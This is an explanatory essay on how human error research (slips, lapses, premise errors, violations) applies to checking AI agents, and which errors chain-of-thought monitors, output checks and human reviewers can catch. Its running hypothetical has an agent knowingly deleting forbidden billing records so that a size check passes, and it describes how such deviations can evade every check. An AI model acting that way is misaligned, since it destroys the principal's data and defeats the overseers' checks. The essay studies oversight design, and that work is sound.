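# Which kinds of AI error monitors and human reviewers can detect

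## Four kinds of error and three ways of checking an AI

Human error research, a field between psychology and safety engineering, studies how people's actions go wrong, who notices, and what helps them notice sooner. Much of it comes from aviation, nuclear power and medicine. One of its better-known findings is that people usually notice when they fail to do what they intended, but often need someone else to point out that the intention itself was wrong.

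AI agents raise the same problem in a new setting. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software, such as by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Its errors can do damage while no person is using the computer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. Developers therefore check their agents using programs that read the agent's reasoning, automatic tests of its work, and human reviewers. Which errors do these checks catch, and do some kinds get past all of them?

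To work out which AI errors monitors and human reviewers can detect, we need to sort errors by how they come about, because different types of error have different mechanisms and call for different methods of managing the risk. The British psychologist James Reason made this argument in *Understanding adverse events* (1995), and he also supplied the most widely used way of sorting errors.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

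*Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, recounts how Reason became interested in the subject. In the early 1970s, he was making tea when the cat howled for its dinner, and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. His plans to make tea and to feed the cat were both sound, but his action strayed from one into the other. Reason's working definition of error covers any planned sequence of mental or physical activity that misses its goal, unless chance intervened. A pedestrian knocked down by falling space debris has made no error, while a golfer whose sliced ball bounces off a tree onto the green has still not played correctly.

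In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution* (2008), Reason sorts errors by whether the person intended to act and whether the actions went as planned. If the person did not intend to act, the event was an involuntary movement and not an error. If the person intended to act but the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. If the actions went as planned but missed the goal, the fault probably lies in the plan, and Reason calls the error a mistake. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) ties each type to a stage of action. A slip is a failure of execution, in which the person does something other than what the plan called for. A lapse is a failure of memory, in which the person forgets the intention and carries out a step late or not at all. A mistake is a failure of planning.

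In Reason's medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney disease has made a mistake. So has a junior doctor who doesn't adjust the dose because he does not know that kidney disease requires it.

Reason distinguished these last two using three levels of performance that he took from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. At the skill-based level, people carry out practised routines with little conscious control. At the rule-based level, they recognise a problem and apply a solution they already have. At the knowledge-based level, they have no ready solution and must work one out. Slips and lapses occur at the skill-based level, and mistakes at the other two. The physician made a rule-based mistake by picking the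 wrong rule, and the junior doctor made a knowledge-based one through lack of knowledge. People detect more of their own errors at the skill-based level than at either of the others, according to SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024), an aviation-safety reference article.

Reason added another category because of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. The operators there made one serious slip that took the reactor's power too low, then deliberately carried on in breach of safe operating procedures. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the next chapter of the same book, Reason describes violations as deliberate departures from rules, usually made without intending harm.

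A violation departs from a rule, whereas slips, lapses and mistakes depart from what the person intended or was trying to achieve, so the categories can overlap. Reason coined the word "misvention" for a violation that also rests on a misjudgement, and he counts the Chernobyl operators' conduct as the most tragic example. Some violations are correct. When the oil platform Piper Alpha burned in 1988, most of those who obeyed the instruction to gather in the accommodation area died, while a group of divers disobeyed it, climbed down and reached a rescue boat.

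Many violations come from rules that leave no way to do the job. British Rail forbade its shunters to stand between moving wagons, yet some couplings were too short to connect unless the shunter did so. An AI agent is in a similar position when it is told to make a test pass but forbidden to use the only quick way of passing it.

### The premise error

The kind of error that will matter most is the premise error, in which every step of the plan is sound except the belief it starts from. SKYbrary gives the example of a driver who meets a traffic jam on the way to work and takes another route. The driver knows the city and the route is a sensible one, but road works have closed the street. Reason gives a more serious example, in which a family doctor, during a flu epidemic, mistakes a feverish child's meningitis for flu and gives a treatment that may be just right for flu.

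Neither Reason nor Rasmussen has this category, which includes errors from more than one of their levels. The doctor made a rule-based error by applying a good rule in the wrong situation, while the driver's error was knowledge-based because the driver had to think up a new plan. The category doesn't cover all mistakes, because a planner can have the facts right and reason badly from them.

Premise errors are hard to find because they produce no internal contradiction, so anyone who accepts the premise will find nothing wrong with the rest. Unlike a slip, which conflicts with the intention behind it, a mistake is consistent with the plan and shows only in the outcome, as Blavier and colleagues point out.

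The false belief can come from outside the agent. Ezell and colleagues describe a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because the software around it does not pass on all the error messages. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which sorts agent failures into reasoning, control flow and action, has a similar category called "insufficient context", in which the model makes wrong decisions because its input lacks essential information. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "mistake" more broadly than Reason does, for harm caused by a lack of capability or information rather than by misuse or misalignment. It says more capable systems should remove much of the problem. That is more convincing for lack of capability than for lack of information, because a more capable agent may think to look up a missing fact but still have no means of doing so.

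### One database, four failures

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to clean up a database. The agent must make a backup, delete the leftover test tables and leave the billing records alone. When it finishes, an automatic check tests whether the database has shrunk below a set size.

| Kind of error | The agent's stated plan | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Delete the table "orders_test" | Mistypes the name as "orders" and deletes live data |
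| Lapse | Make a backup, then delete "orders_test" | Deletes the right table but never makes the backup |
| Premise error | Delete "orders_2", which it believes to be test data | Deletes "orders_2" as planned; the table holds live data |
| Deliberate deviation | Delete billing records, which it knows it may not touch, so that the size check passes | Deletes them, and the check passes |

"Deliberate deviation" is Reason's violation under a name with less suggestion of guilt.

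An investigator could not tell from the damage alone which of these errors had happened. The slip and the premise error both destroy live orders, and the lapse does no visible harm until somebody needs the backup. Reason makes the same point about people. The psychology may be identical whether someone switches on the kettle instead of the toaster, which is funny, or works the wrong control in a nuclear plant, which can be catastrophic.

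To say that the agent "believes" or "knows" something means only that its stated plan or reasoning treats it as true. All four terms describe how the plan, the action and the instructions relate to one another. In a slip, the command differs from the plan. In a lapse, the plan contains a step that is missing from the log of actions. In a premise error, the action matches the plan, but the plan depends on a false statement. In a deliberate deviation, the action goes against an instruction that the agent's own text acknowledges. None of these definitions requires the agent to have attention that can wander, as a person's can. Ezell and colleagues similarly define an agent's "cognitive errors" as breakdowns in its functions of observing, understanding, deciding and acting.

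The definitions are harder to apply when the agent doesn't write down a plan. If it deletes the billing records without comment, it may have disregarded the prohibition or lost track of it, and a reviewer can't tell which from the log alone. Reason has the same difficulty classifying what people do, and concedes that failure to follow a standard procedure can be both an error and a violation.

Still, the distinctions are usable enough for a rough count. *Taxi* (2026) used a model to score 11,760 steps by AI agents, apparently looking for security flaws in software, and then a program to build categories of error from the 594 most suspicious steps. Wrong tool arguments, such as a path to a file that does not exist, are close to slips. They occurred between 7.0 and 19.3 times per 1,000 steps, depending on the model. Conclusions from a failed or empty search are closer to premise errors, as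 when an agent finds no security code and takes this as proof that there is none. These occurred between 0.0 and 5.6 times per 1,000 steps. The slip-like errors were more frequent in all four groups of models. But a wrong path may itself come from a false belief about where the file is. The scoring model may also detect bad paths more easily than bad inferences, in which case the rate for conclusions from failed searches is too low.

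### What each check gets to see

A record of the reasoning is valuable because the result of an error often doesn't show what kind of error it was. Researchers studying spreadsheet errors had this problem when they tried to use Rasmussen's levels. Rasmussen had watched experienced electricians work on faults, but *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) objects that a finished spreadsheet offers nothing comparable. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) says that one normally has to hear the person think aloud to know whether they were applying a rule or working from general knowledge.

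Many AI systems are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer or act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this text serves as working memory. In the usual design of language models, a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through it. Some of the reasoning on hard tasks must therefore appear in the text, but on easier tasks, such as deleting a table with one short command, the model may write its reasoning out only from habit. Even on hard tasks the record is incomplete, and the text can look harmless while the incriminating part of the computation stays inside the network.

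A chain-of-thought monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads this text along with other relevant information and flags what looks wrong. Developers can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or investigate it. In the database case, the monitor might read the AI's reasoning that "orders_2" looks like test data, or that the billing records are off limits but deleting them would satisfy the check. The monitor cannot check what "orders_2" contains unless someone gives it access.

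An output check is an automatic test of what the system produced or did, and ignores the reasoning. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) describes a simple kind. Agents move objects between bins, and scripts label every logged attempt to take an object from a bin that does not hold it or that the agent cannot reach. This takes no judgement because the logged states and known constraints decide each case. However, the labels don't show whether the agent named the wrong bin by a slip or had a false belief about where the object was. For the database, an output check could confirm that a backup file exists and that the billing table still has all its rows, if somebody thought to write those tests.

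In human review, a person examines the work before or after it takes effect. Depending on what others have kept and handed over, the reviewer may see only the finished result, or also the log of commands and the chain of thought. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep such material for investigators, and note that public incident records usually leave out the chain of thought because it may be sensitive. A reviewer can also know things that aren't in any of these records. For example, the administrator may remember that "orders_2" went live in the spring.

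### Detection rate and false alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well any of these checks works. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of errors that the check flags. The false alarm rate is the share of correct work that it flags.

Say an agent does 1,000 database jobs and gets 50 of them wrong. A monitor flags 40 of the 50, so its detection rate is 80%. It also flags 95 of the 950 correct jobs, a false alarm rate of 10%. Fewer than one in three of its 135 alarms is genuine. If the agent had got only 5 jobs wrong, the same rates would give 4 genuine alarms and about 100 false ones.

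Neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone, because a monitor can catch every error by flagging every job or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on their consequences. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with a high false alarm rate can be useful where having the model try again takes few resources. The burden is greater where a person has to investigate every alarm, and Reason warns that false alarms erode operators' trust in their warning systems.

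The detection rate also has to be broken down by kind of error. Suppose the 50 bad jobs consist of 30 slips, 10 lapses and 10 premise errors. A monitor that catches all the slips and lapses but none of the premise errors detects 80% of the bad jobs, the same rate as a monitor that catches four out of five errors of each kind.

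## Studies of people: which errors are caught, and by whom

Reason believed that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips. In a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, he says mistakes "can pass unnoticed for long periods", and that people may still argue about them after somebody notices. Testing this requires a record of the errors people missed as well as those they caught. Laboratory experiments come closest to providing one, because the experimenter knows the right answers.

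### Detecting one's own errors

Allwood (1984), in *Error Detection Processes in Statistical Problem Solving*, had 16 people think aloud while they solved two statistics problems. Alexander's 1998 thesis, *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, reviews earlier experiments and reports that Allwood's participants detected 69% of their errors. They found 87% of their execution errors, which Alexander treats as slips, but only 52% of their errors in choosing a solution method, which she treats as mistakes.

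Execution errors made up 62% of the total and method errors 21%. Most of the others were skipped steps and errors in higher-level mathematics. If these are percentages of all errors, not just the ones people noticed, people can have found only about a quarter of the other 17%. That would fit Alexander's remark that people seem to have trouble noticing their own omissions.

Thinking aloud also showed how people noticed their errors. Sometimes they suddenly recognised a particular error, or thought they had. Sometimes a result looked odd, but they couldn't say what was wrong with it. And sometimes they found the error during a standard check, made when nothing seemed wrong. Direct recognition exposed 64% of the execution errors and 23% of the method errors, odd results exposed 22% and 26%, and standard checks exposed 2% and 5%. So people caught a larger share of execution errors than of method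 errors only because they directly recognised a larger share of them.

Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, found that people most often detected their errors when a calculation gave an extreme value. The participants detected only 25 of 56 errors, and about half of those were errors of computation. Instructions to check each step eliminated nine errors. Someone who looks for errors only when a value is extreme would miss a wrong method that gives a believable number.

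Rizzo and colleagues (1987) used the same think-aloud method with 16 people who were searching a database. Alexander reports that they made 1,277 errors and detected 1,097 (86%). The study had two conditions. In the first, the complexity of the task varied over four sessions, but the database operations stayed the same so that people could learn them by habit. In the second, people looked for a different item in each session, but always in the same record. The table gives the results for the two conditions in that order.

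| How people detected the error | Slips and lapses | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recognition | 72% / 82% | 42% / 82% | 15% / 29% |
| Suspicious result | 4% / 4% | 35% / 10% | 57% / 37% |
| Standard check | 7% / 5% | 9% / 3% | 10% / 2% |
| Not detected | 16% / 5% | 14% / 6% | 18% / 32% |

In the first condition, people missed mistakes about as often as they missed slips. In the second, they missed nearly a third of their knowledge-based mistakes and hardly any of the other errors, though the figures for slips add up to only 96%, so people may have missed as many as 9% of the slips. The same 16 people used the same software in both conditions, so the size of the gap between slips and mistakes depended on the task.

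The way people noticed their errors varied less. In both conditions, they recognised most of their slips directly, but noticed most of the knowledge-based mistakes they caught because a result looked suspicious. They often needed a suspicious result to find rule-based mistakes in the first condition, but usually recognised them directly in the second. Bove (2002), in *Development and Validation of a Human Error Management Taxonomy*, describes similar associations in later research on the automated control system of a steel mill.

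Rizzo and colleagues also had an explanation for the slips that people missed. Someone working out an unfamiliar problem gives most of their attention to the plan, so they are more likely to make slips and less likely to notice them. Working on a hard problem can therefore lead to undetected slips as well as mistakes.

Reason pooled the results of Allwood, Rizzo and others, and found that people detected 86.1% of their skill-based errors. Alexander objects that this average combines slips and lapses, so it can't show whether people detect both equally well.

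### Everyday life and the hospital ward

People who solve short problems aloud for an experimenter may pay unusual attention to their own work. Sellen instead studied ordinary life, asking 75 people to report all the errors they made during the day and how they noticed them. Her paper *Detection of Everyday Errors* draws on nearly 600 of these errors, from slips of the hand to errors of judgement.

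According to Alexander, another person had to intervene in 15.6% of the cases. People noticed 39.5% of the errors from the outcome and 11.2% from the action itself. In another 7.6%, something physically stopped them, such as a door that won't open because they are using the wrong key. The remaining 26.2% were lapses, which people usually noticed when something reminded them of what they had meant to do. Sellen considered this a different process and didn't analyse it further. Excluding lapses, about one error in five required another person to intervene.

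These figures help show what detection requires. To notice an error from its outcome, people must expect a particular outcome, be able to see what actually happened, be paying attention, and connect the difference with something they did. If any of these is missing, the error may never be recorded in a diary, so we can't use the figures to estimate how many errors people miss.

An observer can count errors that people don't notice and so would never record in a diary. Alexander describes a 1962 study of hospital nurses in which Barker's observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who had noticed none of them. Barker estimated that the hospital had about 51,000 such errors a year, while staff filed 36 reports.

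Omitted doses were the most common error, at 37%. Barker sorted the errors by what happened to the medicine, so some may have come from a wrong plan, but many look like lapses. The nurses worked from medication cards and did not compare them again with the physician's original orders. If a patient then got worse, staff could attribute it to the illness or a reaction to the drug. The nurses therefore had little chance to notice an error from either the paperwork or the outcome. Barker's count probably also leaves out errors that nurses corrected before they reached a patient. If so, it understates how well nurses detected their own errors.

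Laboratory studies of simple reactions found the opposite. In experiments that Blavier and colleagues describe, researchers measured muscle activity while people chose between two responses. Often the muscle for the wrong response began to contract, but the person stopped in time and gave the right one. These abandoned errors were ten times as common as completed ones. People would therefore appear to detect many more of their slips if researchers counted errors from muscle activity rather than from the medicine a patient receives.

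### What a second person notices

If people detect mistakes mainly from their results, they will struggle to detect a mistake when they also misread the results. Woods found this in a 1984 study of nuclear control-room crews. As Blavier and colleagues summarise it, operators easily detected their own errors of execution, but needed an outsider with a "new mind" to detect their errors of diagnosis. An operator who had settled on an explanation of what was wrong could keep believing it even when the data pointed to another, which researchers call a fixation error.

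Van Eekhout saw something similar when 36 marine engineers had to deal with faults in a simulator of a supertanker's engine control room. Alexander reports that the engineers sometimes accepted a partial match between what they expected and what they observed. They had some evidence for their view, so they finished the task without looking for evidence against it.

Someone who takes over a task partway through has not committed to the first explanation of a problem. Bove describes a 1982 study by Cooper and colleagues of anaesthetists who took over from one another during operations. These handovers helped more often than they did harm, and the relieving anaesthetist played an important part in finding errors. Handovers still carry a risk, because the newcomer needs time to understand the situation and the first anaesthetist may not pass on everything about the patient.

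But outsiders are bad at finding some kinds of error. Wioland and Doireau (1995) showed pilots a film of a routine commuter flight and asked them to pick out the errors. According to Bove, the pilots caught few, mainly rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes. Blavier and colleagues cite later work by Doireau and others (1997) in which a third person detected 30% of errors. Outsiders did better if they were experts, if they were watching as the error happened, and if the error was a mistake rather than a slip.

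This is the reverse of what people usually do with their own errors. Bove suggests that observers look at the situation more broadly and do not know what the person intended. In one of Alexander's incident reports, air traffic control cleared an aircraft to descend to 8,000 feet, and the captain understood this but entered 3,000 feet into the altitude alert system. The captain could notice the slip because he knew he had meant to enter 8,000. A passenger looking over his shoulder would have seen only a pilot entering a number, but the first officer could have noticed the slip if he had heard the clearance.

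A second person can also catch a lapse if they have the right information. A controller told Bove about a night shift on which he promised to tell the pilot of a light aircraft when to turn for landing. Then his wife rang about her broken-down car, and another controller rang about an emergency flight. The first controller forgot the turn until the pilot asked whether he should be turning soon. The pilot could notice the omission because he was expecting the instruction. Afterwards the controller began asking pilots to report at set distances, so that their calls would remind him.

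Detection also depends on what observers are looking for. In a preliminary study by Mogford and colleagues, which Bove reviews, expert instructors watched five recordings of air traffic, looking for controller errors that would bring aircraft too close together. Every recording contained one, and the instructors identified it in nearly every case. Finding unannounced errors in a film of a routine flight is harder, which may explain much of the difference between the two results.

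When a second person notices an error, they still have to convince whoever can correct it. In a British incident that Bove recounts, a controller told a Boeing 767 at flight level 280, or roughly 28,000 feet, to maintain level 310. The pilot replied "up to 310" and began to climb towards a Boeing 747 at that level. The controller didn't notice the reply. A colleague saw the climb on the radar and tried to alert her, but she answered that the 767 was not on her frequency, although she had just talked to its pilot. It took several attempts by two colleagues before she called the 767 and ordered it to avoid the 747.

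Sasou and Reason (1999) distinguish three ways a team can fail to correct an error: nobody else notices it, someone notices but doesn't tell the person responsible, or that person is told but doesn't correct it. The controller's colleagues noticed the error and pointed it out, but it almost went uncorrected. An experiment that only asks observers to spot errors can measure only the first kind of failure.

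### Who caught the errors in aviation incidents

Alexander's own study used reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA set up in 1975. Pilots and others can report unsafe events to it in confidence. Those who report an unintentional breach of the rules within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

She reviewed 1,091 reports from commercial passenger flights and kept 245. She dropped reports of events such as bird strikes, in which the crew had made no particular error, and many that didn't explain how the error was discovered. Two researchers classified each report independently and discussed any disagreements. They found 49 slips, 101 lapses and 94 mistakes.

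In one of the mistakes, a captain was waiting for an automated voice to call out 30 and 20 feet before he raised the aircraft's nose for landing. He didn't know that the system leaves out these calls when the aircraft descends through those heights too quickly, and he landed very hard. This rule-based mistake is also a premise error, because waiting for the call was a good rule only if the call was going to come.

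The reports identified who had caught the error in 218 of the classified cases.

| Who caught the error | Slips (43) | Lapses (85) | Mistakes (90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who made it | 14% | 26% | 19% |
| Another crew member | 26% | 16% | 22% |
| Air traffic control | 60% | 52% | 56% |
| Other ground staff | 0% | 6% | 3% |

Controllers caught most errors of every type, and Alexander found no significant difference between the types. The pilots caught even fewer of their own slips than of their mistakes, which seems to contradict the laboratory results. But Alexander points out that pilots tend to file reports to gain immunity for deviations that a controller has already seen. A captain who enters the wrong altitude and corrects it two seconds later has nothing to report.

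Alexander therefore takes the small number of slips in the database as evidence that pilots correct most of them early. This is plausible, but we can't be sure without knowing how many slips the pilots made, including those that were never reported. Slips might also be rare in the database because they less often take an aircraft off its course or altitude.

Accident records have a different bias, because they contain errors that nobody caught in time to prevent harm. Alexander reports that in Wiegmann and Shappell's study of US Navy and Marine Corps aviation accidents, mistakes were the most common type of error in both major accidents (58%) and minor ones (55%). This could be because mistakes go uncaught for longer than slips, or because they are more dangerous.

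Alexander was surprised to find that pilots caught 12 of 24 knowledge-based mistakes themselves, but only 3 of 29 rule-based mistakes and 31 of 164 skill-based errors, a statistically significant difference. Her explanation is that people who apply a familiar rule feel sure of it and don't look for contrary evidence, while people who are improvising know they might be wrong and check whether their solution has worked. Twenty-four cases are too few to overturn Rizzo's finding that knowledge-based mistakes can be the hardest to detect, but the result suggests that people's confidence may matter as much as the complexity of their error.

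#### The misheard clearance

Pilots cannot notice some errors, however careful they are. They take their altitude and course from a controller's instructions, called clearances, and Alexander considers what happens when a pilot misunderstands one. If the controller clears an aircraft to 10,000 feet and the pilot hears 11,000, the pilot enters 11,000, climbs to that altitude and levels off. The altimeter then matches the clearance as the pilot understood it, so comparing the two never reveals the error.

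When a pilot mishears an assigned altitude, the controller can notice the error because she knows which altitude she assigned and can see where the aircraft is. The other pilot can notice it too, if he heard the clearance correctly. They may be no better than the first pilot at reasoning or paying attention, but they can catch the error because they are comparing the aircraft's altitude with the right number. If the second pilot misheard the clearance in the same way, he would miss the error too.

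Pilots read clearances back so that controllers can catch such misunderstandings before the aircraft moves. Bove credits this procedure with helping crews and controllers correct most miscommunications in time. But it works only if the controller listens to the readback. The Boeing 767 pilot's reply contained the information the controller needed, but she didn't notice it.

Alexander expected this protection to weaken under plans to let pilots change their flight paths without permission. Under the existing system, controllers knew both what a pilot intended and where the surrounding traffic was. Under the new plans, they would no longer know the pilot's intentions, so they could not tell an error from a choice. Pilots could compare their actions with their own intentions, but might not know enough about the surrounding traffic to judge whether those intentions were safe.

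#### The same deviation from different errors

A controller can catch a deviation in altitude, course or heading by comparing the aircraft's position with its clearance, without knowing what kind of error caused it. Of the 88 altitude deviations in Alexander's sample, 19% came from slips, 48% from lapses and 33% from mistakes. The 79 deviations in course or heading were split more evenly, with 29% from slips, 33% from lapses and 38% from mistakes.

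The cause of a deviation matters to an airline that wants to prevent the next one or help its crews notice it sooner. Of the lapses that crews noticed themselves, they caught 47% in a routine check. Of the mistakes they noticed themselves, they caught 32% in a routine check and 35% through the outcome of an action other than its effect on how the aircraft flew. Alexander found no significant difference between the error types in how crews noticed them, and the sample was small (36 lapses and 37 mistakes). Still, routine checks seem a promising way to catch lapses, since a pilot who forgets to act has no new result to look at. They would not help a pilot who misheard the clearance, because that pilot would check the altimeter against the wrong number.

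### Deliberate deviations in the cockpit

Alexander left intentional violations out of her study because they "do not require or involve the detection of an error". That is true only for the people who commit them, who already know what they are doing. A controller or an airline may still need to detect a deliberate deviation, and the person responsible may not want to help. The reporting system would have been a poor source of such cases anyway, since it offers to waive penalties only for unintentional violations.

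Line Operations Safety Audits provide some evidence about deliberate deviations from procedure. In these audits, trained observers sit in the cockpit during ordinary flights and record what the crew does. Crews take part voluntarily, and the airline can't use the observations to punish them. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports on an archive of more than 20,000 observations from over 70 airlines. Observers recorded at least one such deviation on 49% of the flights.

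Most of the common errors seem minor, such as going through a checklist from memory or leaving out an altitude call. Others were more serious, such as continuing a landing that the rules required the crew to abandon. About one in five of the errors had a bad outcome, such as a further error.

The observers have to infer a crew's intentions. If a crew misses the same call four or five times during one phase of flight, the observers record a single deliberate deviation. In other cases the crew openly discusses breaking the rules, even with the observer sitting behind them. James Klinect, who runs the organisation that collects the data, said this approach is "not perfect, but it gets us close".

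In one example, a controller told the crew of a Boeing 777 to maintain 160 knots during the approach. The captain told the first officer to ignore the instruction so that the aircraft would be stable by 1,500 feet, and the crew set a speed of 126 knots. The first officer offered to set 160, but the captain refused. He never told the controller what he was doing.

The observer could record this as deliberate because the captain had said so. The controller on the ground could at most have seen that the aircraft was flying too slowly, and would have had to guess whether the crew had misheard, entered the wrong speed or decided to disobey. The first officer knew exactly what was happening, but the captain's authority prevented a correction.

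The audits don't give a detection rate for deliberate deviations, because there is no independent record of what the crews intended. If a crew quietly breaks a rule once, the observer may record an ordinary error or notice nothing. Pilots may also behave better with an observer in the cockpit. Either would make the 49% figure too low. A crew that keeps missing a call may just be forgetting it, which would make the figure too high. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, argue that attributing an error to somebody is always partly a social and psychological judgement. The attribution is especially uncertain when the observer has to judge intent.

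Observers also recorded more unintentional errors on flights with deliberate deviations: an average of 2.1 on flights with no deviation, 3.9 with one, and 7.5 with two or more. The crews faced about the same number of outside difficulties, such as bad weather, so harder flights do not easily explain the difference. Careless crews might be more likely both to break rules and to make errors, but some of the rules they break exist to expose errors. A pilot who does a checklist from memory may leave out the item that would have reminded him of a forgotten step, and one who skips the altitude calls gives his colleague one less chance to notice a wrong altitude.

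### How far the rule holds

People checking their own work tend to catch slips more readily than mistakes, but they still catch some mistakes. Allwood's subjects found about half of their wrong methods, and in one of Rizzo's conditions people found mistakes as readily as slips. Lapses don't fit the pattern well, even though researchers often group them with slips. Outside observers can catch mistakes more readily than slips, because they can often recognise a bad plan but can't recognise a slip without knowing what the person meant to do.

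The evidence better supports a narrower rule, that people can catch a slip by comparing what they did with what they intended, but to catch a mistake they need something outside the plan, such as an odd result or a colleague with better information. When the plan rests on a false belief and nothing looks odd, more care by the same person will not help, and neither will a second person who shares the belief. The rule doesn't cover deliberate deviations, because the person responsible already knows about them. We can't tell from the cockpit audits how many of these everyone else misses.

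## The argument from human error to AI oversight

The argument that some AI errors can pass every check starts from the case of two pilots who mishear the same clearance. It applies that case to AI agents and their checkers, and it has five steps.

1. To detect an error, a checker has to notice a mismatch between a record of the work and a reference, meaning whatever the checker compares the work with.
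2. A slip or a lapse conflicts with the agent's own plan. A premise error follows the plan and conflicts only with the facts. A deliberate deviation also follows the plan, and conflicts only with the rules or with the wishes of the principal, the person or organisation the agent works for.
3. A checker can therefore catch an error only if the record shows the deviation and the checker has a reference that does not contain the same fault.
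4. Chain-of-thought monitors, output checks and human reviewers often get their facts from the agent or from the same documents as the agent. Often they also see only results, which an agent that breaks a rule can make look right.
5. So a premise error or a deliberate deviation can pass all three, while a slip or a lapse usually conflicts with something that at least one checker has.

The first three steps are close to definitions, so anyone who rejects the conclusion will probably reject the fourth. The fourth step is a claim about how companies build their checks, and it could be true of some companies but not others.

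### Detection as a comparison

Norman's *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) defines a slip by comparing what people did with what they meant to do. Alexander describes the comparison more generally, saying that detecting an error from its effects requires feedback about the action or its outcome, a reference value, and a way to compare the two. Research on AI agents uses much the same idea. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), an error detector compares the trace, the record of what the agent has done so far, with the goal of the task, and either flags the current step or leaves it alone.

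The goal is only one possible reference. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article about AI systems that write, protect and attack software, distinguishes three others: the model's expectation, a written specification, and the requirement the system exists to meet. In the database case, the agent expects "orders_2" to hold test data, the specification is to delete leftover test tables, and the requirement is that the company can keep filling its orders. Deleting the table fits the agent's expectation and seems to fit the specification, but violates the requirement.

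A checker can miss an error that would be obvious with the right reference. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer. A second model judged this reply three times without the passages and found nothing wrong. When it had the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

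Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. On a set of claims with source documents, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the sources and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The score averages the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone, so guessing would give 0.5. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, yet the worst judge with the sources beat the best judge without them. However, most of the numerical predictions derived from their theory failed. The results support the general idea that missing information limits a judge, but they don't support a formula for how much it does so.

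Sometimes a monitor's input contains nothing that distinguishes an error from a correct action. For example, agents at two companies could produce exactly the same text and commands, ending with the deletion of "orders_2", when the table holds test data at one company and live orders at the other. A monitor that reads only the text and commands has the same input in both cases, so it is equally likely to flag either one. Over many such pairs, its detection rate equals its false alarm rate, which is no better than flagging jobs at random. A more intelligent monitor with the same input would do no better.

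Real cases are rarely this simple, because a premise error may leave other traces. For example, the agent may have deleted the table without looking inside. *When to Intervene?* counts unsupported assumptions among the errors that agents make. A monitor can detect an unsupported assumption without knowing whether it is false, by comparing the record with a rule of good practice, such as looking at a table before deleting it. But if most of an agent's unchecked assumptions are true, a monitor that flags them all will raise many false alarms.

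How easily a monitor can detect a false belief also depends on what the belief is about. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) describes "input parsing errors", in which a model misunderstands the question and then reasons coherently from its misunderstanding. These are premise errors, but a monitor that has the original question can check the model's reading against it. False beliefs about the instructions should therefore be easier to catch than false beliefs about the world.

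### The database example under three checks

Suppose the monitor reads the company's instructions, the agent's chain of thought and its commands, but cannot query the database. The output check tests only whether the database has shrunk below the set size. The human reviewer has the log of commands and the agent's closing summary.

In the slip, the agent plans to delete "orders_test" but types "orders". The monitor can detect the mismatch because it has access to both names. If it had only the reasoning, it would find a sound plan. The size check passes because deleting a table of live orders also shrinks the database. The reviewer can catch the slip by comparing the log with the summary, but has to read the table names closely.

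In the lapse, the agent never makes the backup. The log contains no wrong command, so the monitor has to remember the promised backup and notice that no command made it. Blavier and colleagues report that omissions are harder for people to detect than any other kind of error. A program has an advantage here because a one-line test for the backup file would expose the lapse every time, but there is no such test for the size check.

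In the premise error, the monitor reads that "orders_2" looks like test data and then sees a command to delete "orders_2", which is consistent with that reasoning. The size check passes, and the reviewer approves the command unless they remember that the table went live in the spring. The company could add a test that compares the remaining tables with a list of live ones, but that test would also pass if the list dated from before the spring or if the agent wrote it. Ghanem makes the same point about software: when one process writes both the code and its tests, both rest on the same assumptions about what the code should do.

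In the deliberate deviation, the agent writes that the billing records are off limits and that deleting them would satisfy the size check. This may be the easiest of the four cases for the monitor, because it has both the rule and the agent's admission that it is about to break the rule. The size check passes, as the agent intended. A reviewer who reads the log and knows the rule will object, but one who reads only a summary that lists the clean-up as successful will not.

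All four errors pass the size check. An output check catches what its author thought to test for, so it can miss slips even though they are simple. The table turns these cases into general predictions, without percentages because the argument includes none.

| Kind of error | Chain-of-thought monitor | Output check | Human reviewer | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Catches most if it sees the actions as well as the reasoning | Catches those that affect something it tests | Catches some, if the plan and the log are both available | Monitors with both plan and actions miss slips as often as premise errors |
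| Lapse | Catches fewer than it does slips | Catches nearly all omissions of steps it tests for, and no others | Catches few without a checklist | Monitors and reviewers notice missing steps as readily as wrong ones |
| Premise error | Catches few without its own access to the facts | Catches few if its author shared the false belief | Catches those that conflict with what the reviewer knows | Checkers without the facts catch most, and raise few false alarms |
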